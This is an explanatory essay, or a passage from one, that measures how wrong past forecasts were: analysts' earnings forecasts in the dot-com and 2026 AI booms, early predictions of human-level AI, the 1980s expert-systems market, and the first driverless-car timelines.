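In September 2001, a year and a half after the Nasdaq's peak, analysts expected S&P 500 earnings for that year to be about 8% lower than in 2000. By that estimate, a forecast of 15% growth would already have had a size error of 1.25 after one year (1.15 divided by 0.92). McKinsey noted that analysts still forecast earnings growth of more than 15% for each of the next two years, when forecasts for growth in the whole economy were around 5% before adjusting for inflation.

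Keeping the same growth rate after a fall in earnings is still a cut in the forecast. If earnings in 2000 were 100, growth of 15% a year would have taken them to 152 in 2003. Growth at the same rate from the lower 2001 figure gives:

92 × 1.15² = 122

Analysts had in effect lowered their forecast for 2003 by a fifth. They allowed for the loss from one bad year but assumed growth would then resume at the boom's pace.

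Forecasts for technology companies were still high in January 2003. *Analysts still coming up rosy* (Brown, 2003) reported that analysts expected 82 of the 91 technology companies in the S&P 500 to grow by more than 10% a year, and 18 to grow by more than 20%. Some analysts conceded that their growth rates were optimistic. But some of the targets were easier to reach than they looked, because earnings were so depressed. The broker Charles Schwab, for example, needed to earn only 40 cents a share in 2003 to grow by 38%.

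Strong economic growth then brought earnings up to the forecasts for 2003 to 2006, one of the few periods when McKinsey found the forecasts accurate. These profit forecasts show no clear parallel to the gloom that followed the railway mania, when experts thought traffic had peaked.

### Overreaction to good news

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, argue that analysts overreact to real news. They compare an analyst to a doctor reading a positive test for a rare disease. The result makes the disease more likely, but a doctor who forgets how rare it is will overestimate the chance that the patient is ill. Similarly, strong profits make it more likely that a company is the next Google, but an analyst may overestimate that chance by forgetting how rare such companies are.

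In their model, an analyst has an estimate of a company's underlying earning power and revises it when earnings differ from what the analyst expected. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (1 + θ) × surprise

K is the weight that analysts should give the surprise. It is close to 1 when earnings are a reliable guide to the company's prospects and lower when they fluctuate a lot. θ measures overreaction and is zero for a rational analyst. The economists simulated the model with different values of θ to find the one that best matched the real forecasts and earnings. They found that analysts react about twice as strongly as they should. If good results justify raising a growth forecast by three points, analysts raise it by about six.

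The team sorted companies into ten groups by analysts' forecasts of earnings growth each December from 1981 to 2015. The average forecast in the top group was 38% a year. Earnings per share in this group had typically risen by 56% in the three years before the forecast. In the three years after it, they rose from 16 cents to 21 cents, although the forecasts implied 70 cents. Dividing the forecast by the result gives a size error of 3.3. Compounding 38% growth from 16 cents gives 42 cents and a size error of 2, so the error depends heavily on how one averages the companies. Shares in the top group returned 3% in the following year, compared with 15% for the group with the lowest forecasts.

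Forecast revisions are a better test of overreaction than high forecasts that turn out too high, because any group of forecasts chosen for being high will include many that are high by mistake. If analysts used news correctly, the size of a revision would not predict the error in the new forecast. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024) found that the more analysts raised a forecast, the further earnings tended to fall short of it, both for the S&P 500 as a whole and for individual companies. Predictable disappointments in a company's earnings also went with low returns on its shares, even when 1998 to 2002 and 2007 to 2009 were left out. Analysts therefore seem to overreact routinely, and a boom gives them more good news to overreact to.

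In *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and their co-authors report that optimism about S&P 500 earnings growth coincides with a boom in business investment, and that disappointing earnings and an economic contraction follow one to two years later.

The evidence on share prices is weaker than the evidence on forecasts. Iachan and Riva (2024), in *IBES and Market Returns*, used data up to 2022 and found little evidence that growth forecasts predict overall market returns. Earlier results weakened when Iachan and Riva added other variables or more years. Their criticism is about returns, so it does not change the evidence on how accurate the forecasts were.

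The overreaction account also cannot explain why the average forecast is too high, because in the model overreactions to good and bad news cancel out across companies. It implies that analysts should be too pessimistic about companies with bad news, but forecasts for the lowest group were too high as well.

### Conflicts of interest

The banks that employed analysts had a reason to want high forecasts for every company that might hire them, because a gloomy forecast could cost a bank its fees for selling the company's shares and bonds. *The Relation Between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth and Stock Price* (Dechow, Hutton and Sloan, 1999) cites a newspaper report from that year about Conseco, an insurance company. After an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney downgraded Conseco's shares, its chief executive reportedly complained and threatened to withhold business. Conseco confirmed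 that the bank had no part in its offerings that year.

Dechow and her co-authors examined 7,169 growth forecasts made around 1,179 share offerings between 1981 and 1990. On average, analysts forecast growth of 16.2% a year for the next five years, but earnings grew by 5.7%. They then separated affiliated analysts, who worked for the lead bank selling the shares, from the rest.

| Analysts making the forecast | Number of forecasts | Average overestimate of yearly growth |
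| --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliated, no unaffiliated forecasts for the offering | 131 | 14.8 points |
| Affiliated, offerings with both kinds of analyst | 491 | 14.3 points |
| Unaffiliated, offerings with both kinds of analyst | 2,938 | 10.5 points |
| Unaffiliated, no affiliated forecasts for the offering | 3,609 | 10.0 points |

When affiliated and unaffiliated analysts covered the same offerings, the affiliated analysts' forecasts were too high by an extra 3.8 points, about a quarter of their total error. Affiliated analysts also made higher forecasts when their employers earned higher fees. This suggests that the conflict of interest mattered, but a company could also have chosen the bank whose analyst sincerely admired it most. The comparison is also imperfect because offerings with more affiliated analysts count for more in the affiliated average.

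Affiliated analysts made only 9% of the forecasts. Removing their forecasts would lower the average overestimate from 10.6 points to 10.2. Unaffiliated analysts could also have had conflicts of interest, since their employers may have hoped to underwrite the company's next offering.

In April 2003 ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle accusations by US regulators that banking business had influenced their research. They also agreed to keep their analysts separate from their bankers. McKinsey found that analysts' long pattern of optimism continued despite the rules against conflicts of interest introduced in the 2000s. This finding is a crude test of the reforms, because forecast errors shrink when the economy speeds up and grow when it slows, regardless of the rules.

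### How much each explanation covers

Comparing the five groups of companies that Chan and his co-authors followed gives a rough split of the error between overreaction and general optimism. Forecasts were 5.8 points a year too high for the middle group and 12.9 points too high for the highest group. Overreaction should cause little error in the middle group, so it could account for up to about seven points of the error in the highest group, or slightly more than half. The other 5.8 points look like general optimism about almost every company. Direct ties to a share offering explain little of it, because so few analysts had them. The hope of future fees may explain more, but these data can't separate that hope from sincere optimism.

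The four-point rise in forecasts during the boom is harder to divide among possible causes. Bordalo and colleagues found that sustained earnings growth and the previous level of the forecast together account for about a third of the variation in yearly revisions to the S&P 500 forecast. Some of the rest may reflect other news, such as the arrival of new technologies. Conflicts of interest may also have become stronger as companies sold more shares, but Dechow and her co-authors only studied offerings up to 1990, before the boom.

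### Profit forecasts in the AI boom

In May 2026, analysts' forecast of long-term profit growth for the S&P 500 reached 20.2%, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *Earnings-Led Meltup* (2026). That was above the dot-com peak of 18.6% but below the level reached during the pandemic. Sharpe's figure for early 2000 is lower than 18.6%, probably because he weighted the companies differently. The index includes the largest buyers and makers of AI chips, and the newsletter attributes investors' confidence to expectations of almost unlimited demand for computing power.

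Near-term forecasts were also rising. In the same month, analysts expected information technology companies' earnings to grow by 47% in 2026 and 25.9% in 2027 (Carey and Leonteos, *S&P 500 Index Earnings & Revenue Growth Rate Estimates*, 2026). By July they expected S&P 500 earnings to grow by 25% over the coming year, and *Surging Wall Street profit forecasts fuel fears of 'earnings bubble'* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported worries that the estimates themselves had become a bubble.

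Analysts had raised their estimates mostly because companies had beaten earlier ones for two quarters. Overreaction usually begins with good news like this, but so do justified increases in forecasts. The long-term forecasts from 2026 cannot be scored until about 2029 to 2031. Growth of 20.2% a year would multiply earnings by 2.5 in five years. S&P 500 earnings have grown by about 7% a year since the 1950s, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). If they grow at that rate instead, the size error (forecast earnings divided by actual earnings) will be 1.8 after five years.

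## Predictions of human-level AI, 1956 to 1973

The first boom in artificial intelligence was in research funding, mostly from governments, rather than in share prices. A reputation for being near a breakthrough helped researchers win grants. The field took its name from a funding request to the Rockefeller Foundation, part of which is reprinted in *Dartmouth AI Conference 50 Years Ago* (Zach, 2006). The main funder soon became the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department formed in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, according to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018).

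The early researchers had little to sell, so they left hardly any forecasts of revenue or profit. They forecast capabilities, usually as yes-or-no events, for which only the timing error applies. There were no share prices to provide a running record of what people expected, and historians disagree about when the bust began. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, found some histories that describe setbacks from 1966, when the US government stopped paying for machine translation, and others that date the bust to about 1973. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson thought the boom years ran from about 1975 to 1985.

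Grants also gave researchers a reason to exaggerate. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers had promised ARPA too much and felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". In the early 1970s the agency cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

### The Dartmouth proposal and the ten-year predictions

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for ten people to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in one summer.

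Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, found the Dartmouth proposal careful and plausible for its time, but judged its predictions very wrong because all the tasks proved much harder than the organisers had claimed. That judgement fits the organisers' hopes better than their literal wording, which a single advance on one problem would have satisfied. John McCarthy, the lead organiser, said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him because AI was "harder than we thought".

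The proposal's boldest technical claim was that people's inability to write good enough programs held the field back more than the capacity of the machines did. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had about nine kilobytes of memory. Later successes needed far more computing power, so the organisers probably underestimated how much machine capacity mattered.

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a talk in Pittsburgh that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would by then take the form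 of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

Only the chess prediction has a clear test. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). This was 40 years after the talk and 30 years after the deadline. Whether the other predictions came true depends on what counts as an important theorem or considerable aesthetic value. Simon mentioned in the same talk that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that "a competent judge" found interesting, so a lenient critic could have considered the music prediction fulfilled almost immediately.

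The mathematician Richard Bellman complained in 1958 that the predictions were "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they judged the developments to be only a decade away and wanted intellectual leaders to pay attention to them. Garvey thinks the predictions helped persuade ARPA to fund the field. They may have, but American spending on military research would probably have risen anyway, because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik a month before the talk. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

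### Twenty years and a generation

Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground.

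This defence seems weak. Under comparative advantage, people can keep some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, because the machines are best used where their lead is greatest. Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work "technologically", and then separately discussed which jobs people would do "economically". His capability forecast therefore had a deadline of 1980 or 1985, depending on the date of the text, and is now more than 40 years overdue.

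Marvin Minsky, another Dartmouth organiser, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and AI had not reached this level by then. A generous judge might say that it did in the 2020s, about 30 years after the deadline.

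The British mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when intelligent machines would set off explosive progress in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years, but no such machine existed even by 2004. Between 1962 and 1970, his estimate of the time remaining had grown from 16 years to 24.

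The most extreme quotation from the period is probably unreliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that a robot named Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled believing that success might take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find him saying this before 1981.

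### Michie's survey of researchers

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. In one question, they estimated how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and thinks they chose from only five options. Muehlhauser gives the percentages, which total 101 because of rounding.

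| Years until human-level AI | Share of answers | Latest date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 or fewer | 27% | 1992 | Too early |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | 2022 | Too early |
| More than 50 | 42% | None | Correct |

In 2015 Grace pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong, and that the median answer, fifty years, was longer than in almost all later surveys. Researchers in 1972 were therefore much less optimistic than Simon and Minsky had been. But the 50-year answers did not come due until 2022. No computer had shown adult human-level intelligence in all areas by then, so about 59% of the respondents were too optimistic and 42% were right.

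The survey can't show how large the typical error was. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years might have rounded up to 50, and "more than 50" covers both 60 years and 600. Nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, and that his article gives few details about how it was done.

### Who counts as an expert

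The survey and the famous predictions give different impressions of what experts believed. Grace argues that the survey should count for more, because it has 63 respondents while the main collection of AI predictions has only 11 others from before 1980. Public statements also tend to come from people with something exciting to say. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compared later surveys with public predictions by similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later, though only about half of the surveys showed this difference.

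However, the famous predictions date mostly from 1957 to 1967, while the survey followed 15 years of disappointing progress. Even *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from human thought. Without a survey from about 1960, we cannot tell whether ordinary researchers had always been more cautious or had become so.

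Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no dates for human-level AI. He also found some well-placed sceptics. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to convince John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that he was too pessimistic. When Minsky offered bets on future machines, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

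The survey is better evidence than the famous predictions of what researchers believed in 1972, though the predictions better reflect what the public and funders heard. Cautious statements can also be self-serving. Powell (2023) argues that researchers including McCarthy and Michie were disingenuous when they said, at a 1972 conference on the social effects of machine intelligence, that it was too early to speculate about those effects.

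Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but later writers often exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the commercial boom of the 1980s was mainly about narrower systems. He thinks he might have believed the hype if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique, which he considers largely correct. He concedes he cannot be sure, because he read Dreyfus knowing what happened next.

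### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year and compared experts with non-experts. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and that both groups favoured dates about 20 years away. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

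Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the dataset had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so several people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong recalculated the figures using four groups. In the table, AGI researchers are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

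| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The old joke that AI is always 20 years away therefore fits AGI researchers and futurists better than other AI researchers. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The correction shows only that the other AI researchers gave different answers, not that they were more accurate.

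AI Impacts cut the dataset from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and surveys that the original had entered as single predictions. One of these surveys was Michie's, which had 63 respondents and seems to have been entered twice by accident.

In the cleaned dataset, the median prediction was 30 years ahead. All six predictions from before 1980 were for sooner than that. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been:

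(1/2)⁶ = 1.6%

The evidence for unusual optimism is weaker than 1.6% suggests, because the early AI researchers were a small group who knew one another's work.

### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who argued that the field had not delivered what its founders had promised. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trying possibilities may work in a small demonstration, but the possibilities multiply too fast for it to handle a larger problem. According to one history quoted by Muehlhauser, the British government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

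AI researchers replied in print and in a televised debate, where Michie and McCarthy were among Lighthill's opponents. Michie had already made part of their argument in his February 1973 article, which cites Lighthill's forthcoming report. He agreed that the combinatorial explosion was the field's "natural enemy" but thought programs could use stored knowledge to avoid most of the searching. His examples included DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. For one ether there were 11,428,365 possible structures. Using its knowledge of chemistry and data from one instrument, DENDRAL reduced them to 22,366, and data from a second instrument left only one.

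Lighthill was largely right about the general-purpose methods of the time. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was growing very rapidly in 1974, but a few years later its methods still didn't seem to work on larger problems. The combinatorial explosion was less of a barrier in chess. Deep Blue won by looking ahead through possible moves, as Michie had described, but on a much faster computer.

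Michie's own forecasts had mixed results. He wrote that complete but primitive working models of an intelligent system "now seem not very far off", which is too vague to score. He was sure that only knowledge-based systems could solve machine translation, but the programs that eventually translated well learned from huge quantities of text instead of relying on knowledge written by programmers. He could have replied that these programs had acquired the knowledge themselves. He was right that learning general rules from examples was central to intelligence and was the ability researchers understood least.

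Michie was more careful about dates than Simon or Minsky. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, and he left the time needed to reach near-human performance for separate discussion. He also described a conference working party's suggestion that computers might one day let hobbyists publish their own writings. Cheap computers and the internet made this possible without intelligent machines.

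## The expert-systems boom of the 1980s

DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge to avoid most of the searching. Programs like it became known as expert systems and led to AI's first commercial boom. An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, which programmers write by hand. The user enters the facts of a case, and the program applies the rules that fit until it reaches an answer.

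*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a history of AI start-ups, gives an example of a rule from MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. Under this rule, if a patient has meningitis and serious burns, the infection may be bacterial, and no organisms appear in the stained sample, then the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a possible cause. MYCIN's recommendations were about as accurate as a physician's.

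Executives could understand the savings from expert systems without knowing anything about AI. XCON, also called R1, impressed companies the most. It helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computers to customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont was saving about $10 million a year with 100 smaller systems.

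### Forecasts of the AI market

Market researchers disagreed about what to count as AI, so their forecasts need a common benchmark. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* provides the best available figure. It estimates that the world market, including systems that organisations built for themselves, was worth about $900 million in 1993. The market was probably smaller in 1990, so judging forecasts for 1990 against this figure is generous to the forecasters.

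| Forecast | Target year | Forecast value | Size error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Resource Development, 1983 | 1993 | $8 billion | 8.9 |
| INPUT, 1985 | 1990 | $885 million | At least 1.0 |
| *Financial World* magazine, 1986 | 1990 | $2 billion | At least 2.2 |
| Arthur D. Little, 1986 | 1990 | $12 billion | At least 13 |

The 1983 forecast appears in *IRD Report* (Laws 1983), and Phillips reports the two from 1986. The highest forecast came from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that sold AI services.

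The lowest forecast, in INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), looks accurate only because the $900 million it is compared with includes in-house systems. INPUT was forecasting what customers would spend on AI software and services, and sales by outside suppliers made up only about a third of the $900 million. Measured against those sales, INPUT's size error was about 3, and the other three errors also triple. The 1983 forecast included hardware, which the Commerce Department's figure may largely leave out, but this is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

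AI sales grew quickly. International Resource Development estimated them at $70 million in 1983, and growth from there to $900 million in 1993 averages 29% a year, compared with the 61% a year implied by the firm's forecast.

The timing errors are less certain. KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future* reports another research firm's estimate of $11.9 billion for 2002. If the market grew steadily between 1993 and 2002, the $8 billion forecast came true seven or eight years late and the $12 billion forecast about 12 years late. But the market would have had to grow by a third every year for nine years, so that firm may well have counted more products as AI.

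Forecasts for a single year were closer. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter, compares the company's forecasts for 1989 with its later estimates. Cutter had forecast U.S. sales of 7,000 mid-priced tools for building expert systems but later estimated sales at about 4,500, so the forecast was off by a factor of 1.6. For mainframe tools, it was off by a factor of 1.7 in units but only 1.1 in revenue.

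The newsletter also scored its 11 general predictions for 1989 and found eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. It counted as right its prediction that general-purpose tools written in Lisp, the main AI programming language, would "all but disappear". By its own estimate, vendors still sold 970 Lisp-based tools that year.

### Three government programmes

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build new computers and AI software for the 1990s. According to Garvey, its budget was $500 million. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum praised the project in a speech in Tokyo, then toured American universities warning that it was a threat. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan could use AI to become the world's dominant industrial power. Feigenbaum could gain from the alarm because he had co-founded two AI companies,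 Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

The prediction of Japanese dominance was wrong. In 1993 the United States accounted for over 60% of the world AI market, although Japan led in fuzzy logic, a method for controlling machines such as lifts and camcorders. The project itself is harder to judge. American computer scientists called it a failure, but Garvey points out that commercial products were never part of its plan.

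The American response included Strategic Computing, a programme run by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (the former ARPA). *Information Technology R&D*, a 1985 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a plan to spend $600 million over five years and demonstrate major military capabilities within ten. The goals were self-driving vehicles, an assistant for combat pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. According to the study, success depended on scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, had described some of the goals, particularly for the vehicles' vision, as "extremely ambitious".

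Around the end of the ten years, the Commerce Department still listed self-driving land vehicles among research projects. The military had more success with planning. A program called DART scheduled the movement of American forces to Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War, and reportedly saved more than DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. That claim comes from a report that argues for continued government funding, so it deserves some caution.

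Britain, which had cut its AI research after the Lighthill report, began the Alvey programme in 1983 with about $500 million. The programme covered expert systems, chips, software engineering and speech technology. Phillips describes its purpose as educating the market and developing intelligent systems, a goal too vague to score as a forecast. She notes that few British start-ups formed to sell the results.

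### The panel of 1984

The term "AI winter" became known through a panel at the main American AI conference in 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale, who moderated the panel, said that experienced researchers feared expectations were too high. He described a worst case five years ahead, but added that neither it nor a milder version was very likely.

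| McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic Computing collapses | It cancelled new spending on AI in 1988 |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s |
| Every start-up fails | Many did, but the four best-known expert-system firms still existed in some form in 1999 |
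| Large companies lose interest | In about 1993, 70 to 80% of the 500 largest US companies used AI |
| Nobody can get money for AI research | US government funding was about $150 million a year from 1989 to 1994 |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many in the industry replaced "expert systems" with "knowledge-based systems" |

The dates of the two programmes' setbacks come from *AI winter*, a timeline of the field's slumps. Something like the milder version of McDermott's scenario did happen, so his forecast was too hopeful, even though the scenario he described was bleaker than what followed.

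Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He worried that large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to senior defence officials, who would then cut research. He admitted that ten years earlier he had promised results within a decade and had not delivered. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought the underlying problem was a belief that more rules and faster computers would be enough. He expected an "AI dusk" instead of a winter.

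Ohlander's forecast came closest to what happened. He predicted a shake-out among makers of AI computers and expert-system companies in the "not too distant future", while government funding would continue and probably grow. Government spending on AI research rose from roughly $30 million a year before Strategic Computing to $150 million a year around 1990, a large increase even after inflation. But his own agency controlled the programmes he was describing, so he had better information than the others about the funding half of his forecast.

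John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had developed XCON and co-founded the Carnegie Group, an AI company, doubted that disappointed customers would give up on AI. He thought they would learn what it could do and adjust. Many customers did, but this did not save the companies selling to them. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than XCON, McDermott named several but said he did not know how much their owners used them.

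Other insiders had also given warnings. Muehlhauser quotes Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who feared in 1982 that a fad would lead to "great disappointment, as happened before". But none of the panellists gave a probability or a firm date for a bust.

### Why the sellers failed

Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the Lisp language. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987. Phillips explains that ordinary chips were doubling in speed about every 18 months. At that rate, a specialised machine eight times as fast as an ordinary one loses its lead in four and a half years unless its maker keeps improving it. The makers of ordinary computers had far more customers to pay for improvements. Once ordinary computers were fast enough, buyers had little reason to pay more for a Lisp machine, which did not connect easily to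 their other equipment.

INPUT had listed falling computer prices among the reasons AI would grow. Prices did fall, which made expert systems affordable to more companies but also destroyed the businesses that sold specialised hardware.

In 1985 an expert-system package could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation, and INPUT warned that maintenance was expensive too. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that programmers had to write a rule for every condition the system would meet. Each change in products or procedures could therefore require new rules, and the system could not learn them from experience. Few corporate computer departments had anyone who knew Lisp, so the sellers often had to do the work themselves. This turned software companies into consulting firms, which are less profitable and need more staff for every new customer.

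### The product and the field

Companies continued to adopt expert systems after the Lisp machine market collapsed. Cutter estimated that US sales of expert-system tools, including consulting, rose from $87.8 million in 1988 to $104.7 million in 1989. It counted several hundred medium-sized or large systems in use and several thousand smaller ones. Phillips says that companies put very few of the systems they built in the 1980s into use. Both accounts can be right if companies abandoned many more systems than they used.

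Investors did much worse than users. The Commerce Department examined four large, publicly traded AI sellers and found that they lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. Expert systems could do useful, narrow work, as forecast, but forecasts of demand were several times too high.

Hardly anyone in the 1980s was forecasting when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that a search for dated predictions of human-level AI found only three published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. It would therefore be a mistake to count the market forecasts of the 1980s as failed predictions of human-level AI.

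### Forecasts during the slump

The trade press was gloomy after the collapse, and Tech Monitor called the market's response to AI a "bitter disappointment". But people who followed the industry closely often expected a quick recovery. Early in 1990, Cutter announced that "the AI winter is over" and predicted a good year, with 1991 and 1992 even better. It was right about 1990 but wrong about the next two years. From 1989 to 1992, the AI sellers surveyed by the Commerce Department made a profit as a group only in 1990.

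Some of the optimism moved to neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Funding for them had dwindled after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in a 1969 book that simple versions had severe limits. Cutter predicted that neural networks would have few commercial uses in 1989, and later judged its prediction correct. Another firm, Market Intelligence Research, expected sales of neural networks and fuzzy logic to rise from just over $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion in 1998, according to Tech Monitor.

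That forecast required growth of about 65% a year, which would have taken sales to roughly $800 million in 1993. The Commerce Department put the total that year at $150 million, apparently for North America alone. If North America had two-thirds of this market, as it did of AI as a whole, the forecast after two years was already 3.6 times actual sales. The ratio may be lower, because Japan led in fuzzy logic and North America's share of this market may therefore have been smaller.

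The Commerce Department also predicted that neural networks would grow quickly over the next decade and might overtake expert systems. Neural networks did become the basis of the next AI boom, but Garvey dates its start to more than a decade after 1997. People who were pessimistic about neural networks were largely right about sales in the early 1990s but badly underestimated what the technology would eventually do.

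The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in 1986 that computers could only follow rules and would never copy true intelligence. They also correctly predicted another AI winter later in the decade. Their criticism of expert systems has held up better than their broader claim, because later programs made progress by learning from data.

Pessimism about computer chess held up for even less time. In 1996 Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue by four games to two, a defeat that Garvey calls AI's lowest point. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997, so anyone who had expected Simon's overdue chess prediction to stay unfulfilled for many more years was wrong.

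## Driverless cars since 2012

Driverless cars, unlike expert systems, learn much of their behaviour from examples, but their engineers also have to prepare for the very wide range of conditions on public roads. Between 2012 and 2019, Google, carmakers and ride-hailing companies announced dates by which the public would be using them. Large companies and private investors supplied most of the money, so no share price tracked the boom. Several of the best-funded projects closed between 2020 and 2024, while Google's went on to carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week.

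How wrong the forecasts were depends on what counts as success. Success could mean carrying passengers without a driver in one area that a company has mapped in detail, running large fleets in several cities, driving anywhere, or providing most rides.

### Forecasts from 2012 to 2019

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people would experience driverless cars, according to *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*. In May 2014 Chris Urmson, who ran the project, was determined to have the cars ready before his six-year-old son reached driving age, AFP (2014) reported. That meant having them ready by about 2024. In October 2015 he hoped that his 12-year-old son would never need a licence, which meant having them ready by about 2019.

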